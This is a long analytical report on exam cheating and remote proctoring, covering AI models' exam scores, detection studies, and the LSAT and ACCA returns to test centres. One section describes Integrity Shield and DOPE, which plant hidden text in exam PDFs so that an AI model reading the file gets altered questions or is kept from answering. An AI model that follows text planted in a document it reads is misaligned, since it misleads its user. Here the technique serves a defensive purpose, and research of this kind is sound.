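These harms must be weighed against the harm of having no remote exam. In the December–January exam period alone, Tilburg students used an exemption 11,960 times to take a campus exam from home. Some were at risk from infection, but the largest group was foreign students who had returned home. Jägers considered it "a big win" that one of her students could take an exam in pyjamas in Mexico City. She also argued that proctoring had protected the value of diplomas and kept students from falling behind.

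The pandemic made these numbers unusually high, but some of the reasons remain. Travel to a test centre can cost a candidate a flight, a hotel and several days' pay, so the LSAT still exempts some people who live far from one. A candidate with chronic pain or a weak immune system may be able to sit an exam at home but not in a hall. Others rely on an adapted chair, keyboard or screen that a test centre may not provide or allow. A remote exam can be better for these candidates, even with an imperfect detector, because they may be unable to take one in person.

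After the ruling in Pocornie's case, VU Amsterdam apologised to her and said it would reconsider whether it could hold remote exams responsibly. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university named access for students who can't come to campus as an important consideration in that decision.

A choice between home and a test centre, like Tilburg's, would avoid many of these harms. Candidates whose faces the software can't find, or who have no quiet room, could go to a centre, and those who can't travel could stay at home. But the choice wouldn't help candidates who can't travel and are also harmed by remote proctoring. Ogletree objected to the room scan and could not go to campus, and a dark-skinned candidate who is too ill to travel may likewise have to take the exam by webcam. For these candidates, an exam body could let a live proctor override the software's face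 check, or send an invigilator to their home. Both cost more than automated flagging, but only a minority of candidates would need them.

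## AI assistants against monitoring software since 2023

An AI assistant can help someone cheat into a profession only if it can pass its licensing exam. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297, above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

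OpenAI probably ranked GPT-4 too high on the bar exam. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that the ranking fits only score charts for February exams, when most candidates have failed in July. Compared with first-time candidates, GPT-4 ranked at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the written part. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, ranked at about the 2nd. The researchers who had tested GPT-4 rejected this correction, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

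Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 on the bar exam but doubted its written score of 140, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. The dispute matters little for exam security, because a cheater only has to pass. The most common pass mark is 270 for the two parts together, so a written score of 112 would have been enough. The average first-time candidate scores about 144.

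### What models from 2025 and 2026 score

Newer models pass a wider range of exams and tend to do best on multiple-choice ones. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past top scorers on four Indian exams for law school admission and judicial posts. On a written exam for lawyers at India's Supreme Court, five graders marked the model's answers and a human's without knowing which was which. All five gave the human higher marks for practice and procedure, but three gave the model higher marks for ethics.

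Three tests cover exams in other countries. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares eight models with 42 students on essays from the Thai bar exam. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes results for the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam. For *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News gave eight models that year's papers for the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and had two teachers mark the written answers blind.

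| Exam | Model | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai bar essays | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 of 30 | Pass mark 15; 15 of 42 students passed |
| Thai bar essays | GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 of 30 | As above |
| Thai bar essays | Five other models | 8 to 12 of 30 | As above |
| Japanese bar, multiple choice, 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B with document search | 104 of 175 | Pass mark 99; average candidate 118 |
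| Gaokao, physics track, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, iFlytek Spark X2 | 708 of 750 | Among the top scorers in Guangdong |

The Thai study counts only two models as passing, although three reached the pass mark in its own scores. The gaokao questions came from versions circulating online, which may differ slightly from the real exam papers.

The Japanese result is the least impressive but may matter most for security, because anyone can download Qwen3.8-27B and run it on a single professional graphics card, while the owners of models such as Claude and Gemini control access to them. Without document search, Qwen3.8-27B scored only 88, and scores for the same system varied by 10 to 16 points between runs, so it might fail on another attempt.

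A model that passes an exam may still be poor at the work the exam qualifies people to do. *LexRubric* (2026) tested 18 models, and most of the strong ones did better on judicial exam questions than on advising clients. Someone who got a law licence with AI help therefore could not count on equally good help when advising clients.

### Where the help comes from

Help from an AI assistant is easiest to monitor when the assistant runs on the exam computer. Exam software can check for forbidden programs before the exam, block other programs, record clicks and keystrokes, take screenshots and log when the candidate leaves the exam window. But the candidate owns the computer and can change what runs on it, as students assigned to cheat in a study at Twente did. Vendors can add a new cheating program to their checks once they learn of it, but by then some candidates may have used it and received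 their scores.

Exam software receives no data from a second device, such as a phone, so the main response has been to add cameras. When the second camera is the candidate's own phone, as in the TOEFL at home, that phone is also in use during the exam, though the candidate may own another. If the device stays out of view, the remaining signs are the candidate's gaze, typing and timing. Typing can reveal a copied essay, which Duolingo's software looks for, but multiple-choice questions leave only the timing, for example when a candidate takes as long over easy questions as over hard ones.

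Wearable devices also weaken gaze evidence, because the candidate may never have to look away from the screen. Exam bodies such as ETS check for these devices before the exam, but a remote proctor can see a pair of glasses only through a webcam and can't pick them up as an invigilator in South Korea can. Exam staff there now check every pair, according to Stan (2026) in *South Korea checks every pair of glasses after AI cheating scandal*.

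Finally, someone else may answer through a remote connection. A helper with an AI assistant no longer needs to know the subject, which makes it easier for organised cheating services to find staff. An AI agent, a program that operates a computer by itself, could replace the helper. Exam software can look for the remote connection, and a reviewer can compare the log of clicks and keystrokes with a video of the candidate's hands. Text that appears while both hands are still is much stronger evidence of cheating than a glance to the side, unless the candidate dictates answers or controls the computer with their eyes.

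### What an exam log can show

In *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (October 2025), Akçapınar examines how much the log of an exam computer can show. The study followed 52 first-year students at Hacettepe University in Ankara who took a programming exam in a computer laboratory, supervised by their instructor. Some used their own computers. The exam had 25 multiple-choice questions in random order, with 90 seconds for each, and students could not return to earlier questions.

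The software counted how often each student selected text, right-clicked or left the exam window. Browser extensions that answer exam questions can cause all three. The k-means algorithm then sorted the students into six groups, putting those with similar counts together.

| Recorded behaviour | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 34 | 41 |
| All three | 3 | 83 |
| All three | 4 | 77 |
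| All three | 4 | 57 |
| Mostly leaving the exam window | 6 | 72 |
| Only selecting text | 1 | 32 |

Akçapınar considered 17 students, or about 33%, suspicious. That count excluded the student who only selected text, because some people do that as they read. The 17 scored about 72 on average, about 31 points higher than the 34 students who showed none of these behaviours.

The size of the gap makes forbidden help a plausible explanation, since restless or confused students would have no reason to score so much higher. But nobody knew which students had cheated or whether they had used AI. Looking at lecture notes, searching the web or running code in another window could leave similar traces and also raise scores. Akçapınar thinks other sources are unlikely because the random order and time limit made it hard to copy from neighbours, but those measures don't prevent a quick look at notes.

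The 34 students without suspicious behaviour may also include cheaters, because someone who used a phone would have left no trace in the log. The study therefore cannot give a sensitivity or a false-positive rate.

### Predicting suspects from their coursework

In September 2026 Akçapınar applied a new rule to the same 52 students, classifying a student as high risk after suspicious actions on at least five of the 25 questions. The number of suspects rose from 17 to 23, although there was no new evidence that anyone had cheated.

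The scores again look suspicious. Thirteen of the 23 scored 80 or more, while none of the other 29 scored above 76. However, the averages in the first study seem too low for that many scores of 80 or more, so the two papers may use different scales. A 44% cheating rate would also be remarkably high for a supervised exam. Akçapınar cites a survey of 95,513 students at 20 American universities, in which an estimated 9% of AI users had submitted AI-generated work knowing that it might not be allowed. That figure is for coursework, where cheating is easier.

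The new study's main aim was to predict the high-risk group from the first eight weeks of the course. On average, high-risk students viewed course pages 96 times and submitted four assignments, compared with 177 views and nine assignments for the others. At the standard threshold, the model identified 14 of the 23 high-risk students and wrongly included five of the other 29. A lower threshold identified 21 of the high-risk students but wrongly included 14 of the others.

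If 5% of students belonged to the high-risk group and the error rates stayed the same, only about 16% of the model's high-risk predictions would be correct. Even a correct prediction would mean only that the student later right-clicked or left the exam window, not that the student cheated.

Suspecting people in advance can also bias invigilators. A student may open few course pages because of a job, an illness or a good textbook. If invigilators know that a model has flagged this student as risky, they will probably watch more closely, notice more odd movements and take these as confirmation. Akçapınar therefore rules out disciplinary use. The predictions are meant to help teachers offer reminders and support, and teachers should keep them separate from grades and misconduct records. A licensing body usually doesn't teach its candidates, so it could use such a prediction for little except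 deciding whom to suspect.

### Exam documents that mislead AI models

Exam bodies can also alter the exam instead of watching the candidate. *Integrity Shield* and *DOPE*, both published in January 2026 by Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues at Arizona State University, describe two ways to do this. In a PDF or a web page, the text that software reads can differ from the text on the screen. The student sees the normal question, while an AI model that reads the file gets an altered question or text that keeps it from answering.

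Integrity Shield alters exam PDFs to keep AI models from answering correctly. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered about 94% to 97% of questions correctly on ordinary exams, but only 3% to 8% on altered ones. With the stronger version of the system, they gave no usable answers on 92% to 94% of exams. Shekhar and colleagues report that when the models did answer, about nine in ten responses followed the planted errors, which a teacher could later look for.

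That last figure may rest on very little data. The abstract mentions 30 exams, but the limitations section mentions ten. If the models gave no usable answers on more than 90% of the exams, only about one to three exams per model were left for measuring the planted errors.

DoPE has a larger test set of 1,826 exams, both PDFs and web pages. It gives each answer a match value from 0 for the correct answer to 1 for the planted wrong one, and then calculates a score for the whole exam:

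score = average of (weight × match) over all questions

At a threshold of 0.6, DoPE flagged 91.4% of AI-assisted exams and 8.7% of honest ones. If 5% of 1,000 candidates cheated, it would flag about 46 cheaters and 83 honest candidates, so only 36% of the candidates it flagged would be cheaters.

Weak students would probably run the greatest risk of being falsely flagged. On a true/false question, the only wrong answer is the planted one, so every honest mistake counts as a full match. The flags would also add little to a licensing exam, because a candidate who copied mostly wrong answers would fail anyway. Blocking the model is more useful for such an exam, and DoPE did so on about 96% of exams with its best settings.

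Both systems work only if the model reads the exam file. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is much weaker when a model works from an image of the page, and that retyping the questions avoids it completely. The method therefore suits take-home exams better than remote proctoring, where lockdown browsers already make the file hard to reach and the bigger threat is a second device.

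Altered documents may also harm candidates who use a screen reader. Like an AI model, a screen reader works from the text in the file, so a blind candidate might hear a different question from the one on the screen. Shekhar and colleagues say they designed DoPE not to interfere with screen readers, but report no test of this. They had 12 graduate students compare 120 pairs of documents. The students identified the altered version 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but this shows only that the pages looked normal. The Integrity Shield paper lists screen readers among the conditions its tests did not cover.

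An exam body could give candidates who use screen readers an unaltered file, but an AI model could read that file too. Shekhar and colleagues recommend an altered version that staff have checked for accessibility. For a licensing exam, someone would have to test every question with each screen reader the candidates use, because one misread question could change a result.

### Restrictions by AI companies

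AI companies can make cheating harder by switching off functions during an exam, as several Chinese companies did for the gaokao in 2025. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) reports that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao rejected requests to analyse images during exam hours, and that Kimi, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao had similar arrangements.

The companies repeated this in 2026. On 7 June, the first day of the exam, two journalists from Southern Metropolis Daily stood outside an exam site in Shenzhen and sent Doubao a picture of a mock exam paper. Wu and Huo (2026), in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, report that on one phone Doubao replied that the function was closed for the exam and would return after each session, and that on another the upload failed. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also declined to answer.

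The restrictions were narrow. People could still chat by text or ask about photos of food and scenery, according to Wang's *大厂AI，激战高考* (2026), which describes the restrictions as now routine for the gaokao. The restrictions also depended on each company's cooperation. Shortly before the exam, Baidu's staff had not heard of any planned restriction on its assistant, according to Shan. A few days later, the technology outlet Zhidongxi gave the year's mathematics paper to Yuanbao, one of the restricted assistants. It scored 150 out of 150, as reported in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026), so it would have been a great help to a candidate.

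No published figures show how much cheating the restrictions prevented. They were a secondary safeguard, because gaokao candidates sit in supervised halls and may not bring a phone. Such restrictions could matter more for exams taken at home, where candidates have their own devices nearby, but they would be much harder to arrange.

Rejecting pictures of questions during an exam suits the gaokao because 12.9 million people had registered for it (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026) and they take it within a few days, so AI companies can justify a short interruption for everyone else. Professional exams are much smaller, and many take place throughout the year in different time zones. If AI companies rejected pictures of questions during all of them, students could hardly ever use the function for ordinary study. A company could instead block the questions of one particular exam, but the exam body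 would have to share them in advance, which creates a new risk of content theft.

No company can switch off a model that people run on their own computers. With document search, Qwen3.8-27B only just reached the Japanese pass mark. The best online models are still much stronger, but a candidate who is already close to passing does not need one.

### Whether one side has the advantage

Candidates who cheat have the advantage during the exam, because the exam body has to guard against every way of getting help and they need only one that works. Even better software on the exam computer cannot detect a device that isn't connected to it, and a camera shows only part of a room.

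A borderline candidate may also need very little help. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 70, and a candidate would score 60 alone. If the candidate has a 25% chance of guessing a question correctly and an assistant has a 95% chance of answering it correctly, using the assistant adds 0.7 of a mark on average. Help with about 15 such questions is enough to pass. If a proctor had a 2% chance of noticing each use, as in the earlier example, the chance of noticing at least one would be only 26%, compared with 64% for a candidate who used the assistant 50 times.

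After the exam, the exam body has more time and information than the candidate. It can keep the answers, timings and recordings, examine them again when better methods appear, and cancel a score months later. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University whose take-home midterm produced very high scores, used this kind of evidence. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that Serrano and his teaching assistants ran the exam through ChatGPT. For one problem, it produced an odd, convoluted solution instead of a direct proof, and numerous students had done the same.

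An unusual solution shared by many students in a class is good evidence that they used the same source, but weaker evidence against any one student, who may have learned the method from a classmate or during revision. Multiple-choice exams offer even less to compare, because a correct answer looks the same whoever found it. Investigators can look for shared mistakes, but better models make fewer of them. If a model is right 95% of the time, a candidate who uses it for 15 questions will copy only about one mistake.

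AI-text detectors can wrongly flag many people's work, especially in language exams. Shekhar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which detectors wrongly classified 61.3% of TOEFL essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. They also cite Vanderbilt University, which stopped using one detector that year. The university calculated that even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 750 wrongful accusations a year among its 75,000 papers.

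The exam body's biggest advantage is that it sets the rules. It can require a short conversation about the candidate's answers, as Shekhar and colleagues suggest for suspicious cases, or a confirmation test in a supervised room. Either would check what the candidate knows, regardless of which device supplied the first answers. But a conversation by webcam has some of the same weaknesses as the original exam, and a confirmation test still requires candidates to travel.

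## The LSAT: from home testing back to test centres

In February 2026 the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), the American non-profit that runs the LSAT, decided to stop supervising most candidates at home. Since August 2026 nearly everyone has had to take the LSAT, the main US admission test for law school, in a test centre. LSAC's public explanation was about organised cheating services, not AI assistants. According to people who investigated them, these services sold stolen questions and hired out proxy test-takers.

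The LSAT consists of four multiple-choice sections, scored from 120 to 180, and an unscored essay. Candidates began taking it online at home in May 2020, and those outside North America began that October, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. From August 2023, candidates could choose between home and a centre. Above the Law's *LSAC could do something really funny next month with LSAT administration* (2023) reports that 5,000 of the 19,463 people registered for the first sitting under this system had problems, and that some could not get into the test at all. LSAC then gave September's candidates an extra two weeks to switch to a centre.

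According to *No Room for Flexibility* (Kilian, 2026), 61% of candidates chose to test at home in 2023. By August 2025 only 39% did, so many candidates had gone back to test centres before LSAC required it.

### What the cheating services sold

In spring 2025 a Chinese student at an American law school began investigating advertisements for LSAT cheating on the Chinese app RedNote. Spivey Consulting's *LSAT cheating whistleblower podcast* calls him "Travis". He obtained some of the sellers' material and sent it to Dave Killoran, who runs the test-preparation company PowerScore and recognised it as a real test that LSAC had never released. It still contained logic games, a section LSAC has since dropped, and Killoran concluded that someone had stolen it several years earlier. Both men sent evidence to LSAC.

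The most expensive service was a proxy test-taker. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, gives prices of $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. Stolen questions cost less. Killoran told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that proxies copied the questions while posing as registered candidates, and that the services sold the copies to people who could not afford a proxy (*How China Cheats Its Way Into US Law Schools*).

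Stolen LSAT questions stay useful because LSAC reuses unreleased questions months or years later. Killoran suspects that LSAC has few questions in reserve. It went from four sittings a year to eight, and online testing then spread each sitting over several days and several versions of the test. He is judging from outside LSAC, but his company tracks which questions reappear.

On 18 August 2025 LSAC announced that it would suspend online testing in mainland China after the October sitting. LSAC had no test centres there, so the suspension ended the LSAT there until further notice. Susan Krinsky, LSAC's executive vice president, explained in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that the cheating businesses were "becoming increasingly aggressive" and claimed to offer help with virtually every standardised test.

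The suspension could solve only part of the problem. ABA Journal's *Based on allegations of cheating services, online LSAT testing will be suspended* reports that only about 500 people took the LSAT in China in the 2024–25 cycle. Someone in the United States could buy the same questions. Killoran says stolen material appeared in the August 2025 test and again, for a small number of candidates, in September, when there was no international sitting. LSAC told him it had already sent out the September material and could not replace it.

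LSAC also changed the test. FindLaw, a legal information site, says LSAC reportedly built all-new tests from sections it had previously tried out unscored. In January 2026, some versions left out paired reading passages, a format LSAC had used for nearly 20 years. ABA Journal's *After cheating scandal, LSAT moves to in-center testing this summer* describes this as another move against cheating.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people cheated. Killoran guessed that the total over the years was more than a hundred but probably not in the thousands. Killoran and Spivey (2025), in *Statement from Dave Killoran of PowerScore and Mike Spivey*, said the scope was unknown and "could very well be small", although an LSAC spokesperson had told them cheating also happened outside China. The advertisements show that people tried to sell these services, but not how many candidates bought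 them.

Some evidence suggests that cheating was not very widespread. According to LSAC's *Interpreting Recent LSAT Score Trends* (2026), the LSAT remained the best predictor of first-year law school grades in studies of people who took it between about 2016 and 2024. If a large share of scores had been false, we would expect LSAT scores to predict grades less well. But a few hundred cheaters among tens of thousands of candidates would barely affect the prediction, and Travis noticed the flood of advertisements only in 2024, at the end of the period studied.

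### How far AI figured in the decision

Neither the August 2025 suspension notice nor the February 2026 announcement mentions AI, and it plays no part in Travis's or Killoran's account. Impersonating a candidate and copying questions are ways of cheating much older than AI assistants, and a candidate who has already studied the stolen questions needs no help during the test.

The prices suggest that AI assistants had not replaced the human services by 2025, since few people would pay $8,000 for a proxy if they trusted a chatbot to get the same score. But the proxies may have used AI themselves, and candidates who used it on their own would have been much harder for investigators to find because they had nothing to advertise.

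LSAC still has candidates write the essay online under ProctorU's supervision, according to LawHub's *Getting Ready for Your Remote LSAT*. If AI had been LSAC's main worry, the essay would have been an obvious part of the test to move to a centre. This is only weak evidence about LSAC's reasons, because the essay is unscored and candidates gain less by cheating on it.

### What the score holds can show

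Krinsky wrote in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that remote candidates were only about 40% of test-takers but accounted for most score holds, which delay a result while LSAC investigates it. This was the main figure LSAC gave for its decision.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 400 at home and 600 in centres, and LSAC holds 100 scores. If exactly half of the holds concern remote candidates, LSAC has held the scores of 50 out of 400 people at home (12.5%) and 50 out of 600 in centres (8.3%). The remote rate is 1.5 times the centre rate. With *r* as the remote share of candidates and *h* as the remote share of holds:

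remote hold rate ÷ centre hold rate = [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)] × [(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*]

When *r* is 40%, the second bracket equals 1.5. The first is greater than 1 whenever remote candidates have most of the holds, so the ratio must be above 1.5. The ratio depends heavily on the exact share, which LSAC has not published.

| Remote share of holds | Remote hold rate ÷ centre hold rate | Fall in holds if everyone had the centre rate |
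|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 60% | 2.25 | 33% |
| 75% | 4.5 | 58% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 83% |

WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026) says applicants are "far less likely" to have a score held if they test in a centre. That may be true, but LSAC's figure implies only that the risk is at least a third lower.

Even this assumes that both parts of the figure cover the same period, and LSAC does not give the dates. In 2023, when 61% of candidates tested at home, home testers would have had most of the holds even if the hold rates had been equal. If LSAC counted holds over several years but used a recent figure for the share of remote candidates, the true ratio could be below 1.5.

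A higher hold rate at home could also occur without more cheating. Suppose that 2% of candidates cheat in each setting, and that LSAC holds the scores of half of them. Suppose it also holds the scores of 1% of honest candidates in centres and 2% of those at home, where a lost connection or a noise off camera can look suspicious. Among 10,000 candidates in each setting, there would be 198 holds in centres and 296 at home, or almost exactly 1.5 times as many.

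Centres could also have fewer holds because their staff notice less, as Caveon's undercover tests suggest they might. LSAC could help clarify the cause by publishing how many holds in each setting ended with a cancelled score. Krinsky reasonably cites the expected fall in holds as a benefit to candidates, who would face fewer delays.

LSAC's figure on failed tests is easier to interpret because it counts problems that actually occurred. Only a small percentage of candidates have problems that stop them from finishing, but most of those who do are testing remotely. By the same calculation, if the periods match, a remote candidate was at least 1.5 times as likely as an in-person candidate to be unable to finish.

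### Seats, journeys and exemptions

In August 2025, 26,559 people took the LSAT, about 10,400 of them remotely. For August 2026, LSAC planned more than 32,000 seats in centres run by the testing company Prometric, about 20% more than the total number of test takers in August 2025. In LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), Krinsky said registrations for August were up about 5%. If attendance rose by as much, about 27,900 people needed a seat, compared with the roughly 16,200 who used a centre a year earlier.

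That would leave about 4,100 spare seats, but not necessarily in the right cities or at convenient times. Candidates who registered first could book first, and LSAC's *LSAT Inbox* warned that people might not get the centre or time they wanted.

The registration fee rose only from $248 to $253, so the main new cost for candidates is travel. Jackie Kumaran, who directs LSAT operations, said that 93% of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7% within three hours. The other 0.3% can apply to test at home under LSAC's exemption for domestic candidates who live more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with free seats. The nearly 7% who live between one and three hours away generally have to travel, which would be up to about 1,800 people in a sitting as large as that of August 2025.

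LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* requires documents verifying the address where the candidate will take the test, which makes it harder to get a remote sitting by pretending to live far away. Candidates who qualify have a live human proctor and can test only on the Friday.

Medical exemptions depend on what the candidate needs. LSAC may require someone who needs a human reader, for example, to test remotely because the reading would disturb others in a centre. Anyone who lacks the equipment or a suitable room at home then has to ask for a place in a centre. Prometric's centres provide a screen reader, voice recognition and magnification software. Candidates who rely on other programs have to request them in advance, and LSAC may let them use these at home.

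Kilian, who teaches legal studies and mentors future law students, objects that LSAC is burdening the people with the least flexibility because of other people's misconduct. A candidate with a chronic illness could previously choose to test at home, but now has to collect medical evidence, apply on time and persuade LSAC to grant an exemption. Caring for a relative is not listed as a ground for one.

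This is a strong argument about who bears the burden. Kilian's figures on law school applications are less convincing. Shortly before the first home LSAT in 2020, law schools had over 1,400 fewer applicants than the year before, and the release of its scores cut the shortfall by nearly 60%. But the alternative that spring was hardly any testing. The figures show that a home test is much better than none, but they don't show that it brings in more applicants than a test centre does in normal times.

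Some candidates also do better in a centre. Lisa Merritt, a pre-law adviser quoted in The Daily Texan's *National law school admissions test removes remote option* (2026), said many of her students had found the remote test harder and improved when they moved to a centre. This is one adviser's impression, but it is consistent with LSAC's figures on technical problems.

### The sittings since August 2026

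The first sitting under the new rules took place from 5 to 8 August. *Exam Feedback*, a digest of Reddit posts from the test-preparation site Test Ninjas, describes mostly positive reactions to the centres. Some candidates waited an hour or more past their scheduled start, and a few met proctors who did not know about their accommodations. The most serious complaint was that the new test software did not show some candidates the dividers between reading passages. LSAC reportedly extended the deadline for complaints and offered retakes.

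People who post about an exam are not a representative sample, and Test Ninjas wrongly calls this the first sitting in centres since 2020. Still, PowerScore's *Podcast Episode 181* (2026) also mentions formatting errors and trouble with proctors. Moving to centres eliminated problems with candidates' own computers, but not faults in LSAC's software.

LSAC does not appear to have published any figures on holds, security incidents or scores since the change. It still uses holds. LSAC's *LSAT Inbox* (2026) told August candidates to expect their scores on the 26th unless their account had a hold.

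Krinsky had warned in February that testing in centres "is not a panacea". Moving the test cannot recover questions already stolen, so LSAC has to retire them or risk using them again. The services can also steal new ones, since they reportedly paid people to memorise questions and used hidden cameras in person as well as online. A proxy can carry a false identity document into a centre too, but having to travel there and show it to someone probably makes impersonation slower and riskier.

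Mike Spivey, who runs an admissions consultancy, suggested watching how many people now reach the highest scores. That number is a better indicator of cheating than the average score, which a few cheaters would barely change.

But a change in the share of top scores would be hard to interpret. The share of scores between 160 and 180 has been rising for about seven years, which LSAC attributes to more test dates, free practice material and stronger competition for places. These trends could hide a fall in high scores caused by less cheating. People who retake the test are a better comparison. If cheating at home had been common, those who moved from home to a centre should have improved less, on average, than those who used a centre both times.

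## The ACCA accountancy exams: remote sittings withdrawn in 2026

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) ended most home sittings of its exams in March 2026, five months before LSAC did the same with the LSAT. LSAC blamed organised cheating services, while ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, put more of the blame on technology, especially AI tools.

ACCA is a British body that certifies people as competent to work as professional accountants. Candidates pass exams at three levels, complete ethics training and gain practical experience. Members who pass the required exams and do enough audit work can also qualify to audit companies in the UK and Ireland. ACCA's *Report on Regulation 2026* (2026) lists 261,948 members, 455,385 students and 634,766 exams taken in 2025. News reports usually cite over 500,000 students, probably because ACCA advertises 530,100 "future members",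 who seem to include people who have finished their exams but not yet joined.

### From lockdown to withdrawal

ACCA introduced home exams as an emergency measure. It had been following the technology but had no plans to switch to it when China's lockdown forced it to cancel exams there in March 2020 (ACCA, 2020). According to the British Council, which worked with ACCA on the home exams, candidates could take them from 11 June. A remote invigilator supervised the exams, with biometric checks, AI alerts and a recording for later review.

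Suspicions of cheating arose within months. In January 2021 a student posting as accountant100 (2021) shared an email in which ACCA reported "potential irregularities" in the results of remote exams taken in Pakistan the month before. ChatGPT was released almost two years later, so today's AI assistants cannot have been the cause.

ACCA announced the withdrawal on 4 November 2025, in an email to everyone who had sat a remote exam in the previous 18 months. On the same day it stopped selling tokens for remote on-demand exams (which candidates can take at any time of year), except in countries without a test centre. Session exams, held four times a year, moved to centres from March 2026 with the same exception. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* adds that students could use existing tokens until they expired, so some home sittings may have continued after March even in countries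 with centres. ACCA kept its sustainability diploma remote everywhere. The diploma is not part of the main accountancy qualification, so cheating on it probably does less damage.

Little is public about how ACCA reached the decision. Its Qualifications Board, which oversees the exams, met 25 days before the announcement. ACCA's *Minutes* (2025) record an overview of AI at that meeting but no discussion of ending remote exams. The board received an update on remote invigilation in January, but ACCA's *Minutes* (2026) give no details.

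### The place of AI in ACCA's reasons

ACCA's notice to students refers only to concerns about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves" and does not mention AI. Alan Hatfield, the executive responsible for the exams, used nearly the same words in PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025).

Brand was more specific in a late December interview with the Financial Times. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes her as saying that the sophistication of cheating systems was "outpacing what can be put in" as safeguards, and that AI-led technology had brought the problem to a "tipping point". The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* quotes her as saying that people who want to cheat "are probably working at a quicker pace" than ACCA.

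The one concrete example in these reports comes from a student, who told the Financial Times that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* presents this method as part of Brand's own explanation, but The Decoder attributes the story to the student. The account is second-hand and concerns only one person, but the method is plausible, since most of Caveon's undercover testers who used a phone at home photographed questions without being caught.

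### The evidence ACCA published

ACCA gave no detection rate, violation rate or comparison between home and centre exams when it announced the decision. Brand's claim is about a trend, so testing it would require detection rates from at least two dates, and ACCA has published none.

Complaints to ACCA rose from 752 in 2024 to 877 in 2025, and its Disciplinary Committee's hearings rose from 183 to 245. These totals don't show how much exam cheating there was, because they also include every other kind of misconduct, such as misconduct alleged by dissatisfied clients.

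According to PQ magazine, ACCA removed a student in Pakistan from its register and ordered him to pay £9,000 in costs because someone else had been in the room during a remote exam. The recording contained whispering and rustling paper, and the committee concluded from the student's eye movements that he had received a note. A candidate who silently reads a chatbot's answer from a phone makes much less noise, so confirmed cases probably overstate the share of cheaters who rely on human helpers.

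ACCA could still have been right to act without good figures, since its records cannot include cheating it failed to detect. The change also affected relatively few people. In results for early 2024, ACCA (2024) reported that candidates had taken 2,243 of 33,403 on-demand exams (6.7%) remotely. It gave no such figure for session exams, but said that the "vast majority" of students already used centres. It may be reasonable to inconvenience a small minority to protect the value of everyone's qualification, though some in that minority depended on remote exams.

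Cheating cases are also slow to resolve. In 2025, ACCA investigations took 7.2 months on average, and cases that went to a disciplinary hearing then waited an average of 10.7 months for a date. These averages cover all kinds of cases, but they suggest that a student accused of cheating in a remote exam could wait about a year and a half for a hearing.

### The regulator and the audit firms' staff tests

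The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK, and recognises and supervises the bodies that may award the audit qualification. It had been concerned about exam cheating since at least July 2022, when it issued its *Letter to professional bodies regarding exam cheating* (2022) in response to penalties against accountancy firms abroad. The FRC asked the professional bodies and the seven largest audit firms how they prevented cheating and how they knew their controls worked.

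Most of the penalties concerned tests that firms gave their own staff, but the largest case also involved licensing exams. In 2022 EY agreed to pay $100 million to settle US charges that its auditors had cheated on exams, including ethics exams for accountancy licences, and that the firm had misled investigators. The US audit regulator penalised KPMG's Dutch arm in 2024, and in June 2025 it fined the Dutch arms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million.

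The FRC's review covered seven large firms in Britain. In its *Exam cheating review letter*, the FRC wrote that it knew of instances of cheating at firms in this group and that the issues "remain live", but that it had found no systemic problem. It named only KPMG in connection with those instances. City AM goes further, implying that the review found cheating at all seven firms.

These scandals are weak evidence about remote proctoring, because they show that people already working in audit will cheat on a test when they have the chance, but not whether a webcam would have stopped them. The large firms also told the FRC that they did not invigilate any exams for the qualifying bodies. The scandals may still have influenced ACCA, because another one would be more damaging to a profession whose job is to vouch for other people's accounts.

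The FRC's view of remote exams seems to have changed. In 2022 it listed remote invigilation by webcam among the professional bodies' controls against cheating. In *The Financial Reporting Council's report on its supervision of the professional bodies* (2026), it said that remote assessment technology and AI tools had increased the risk of misconduct. It noted that the qualifying bodies had tightened exam security in response, but gave no detection rates either.

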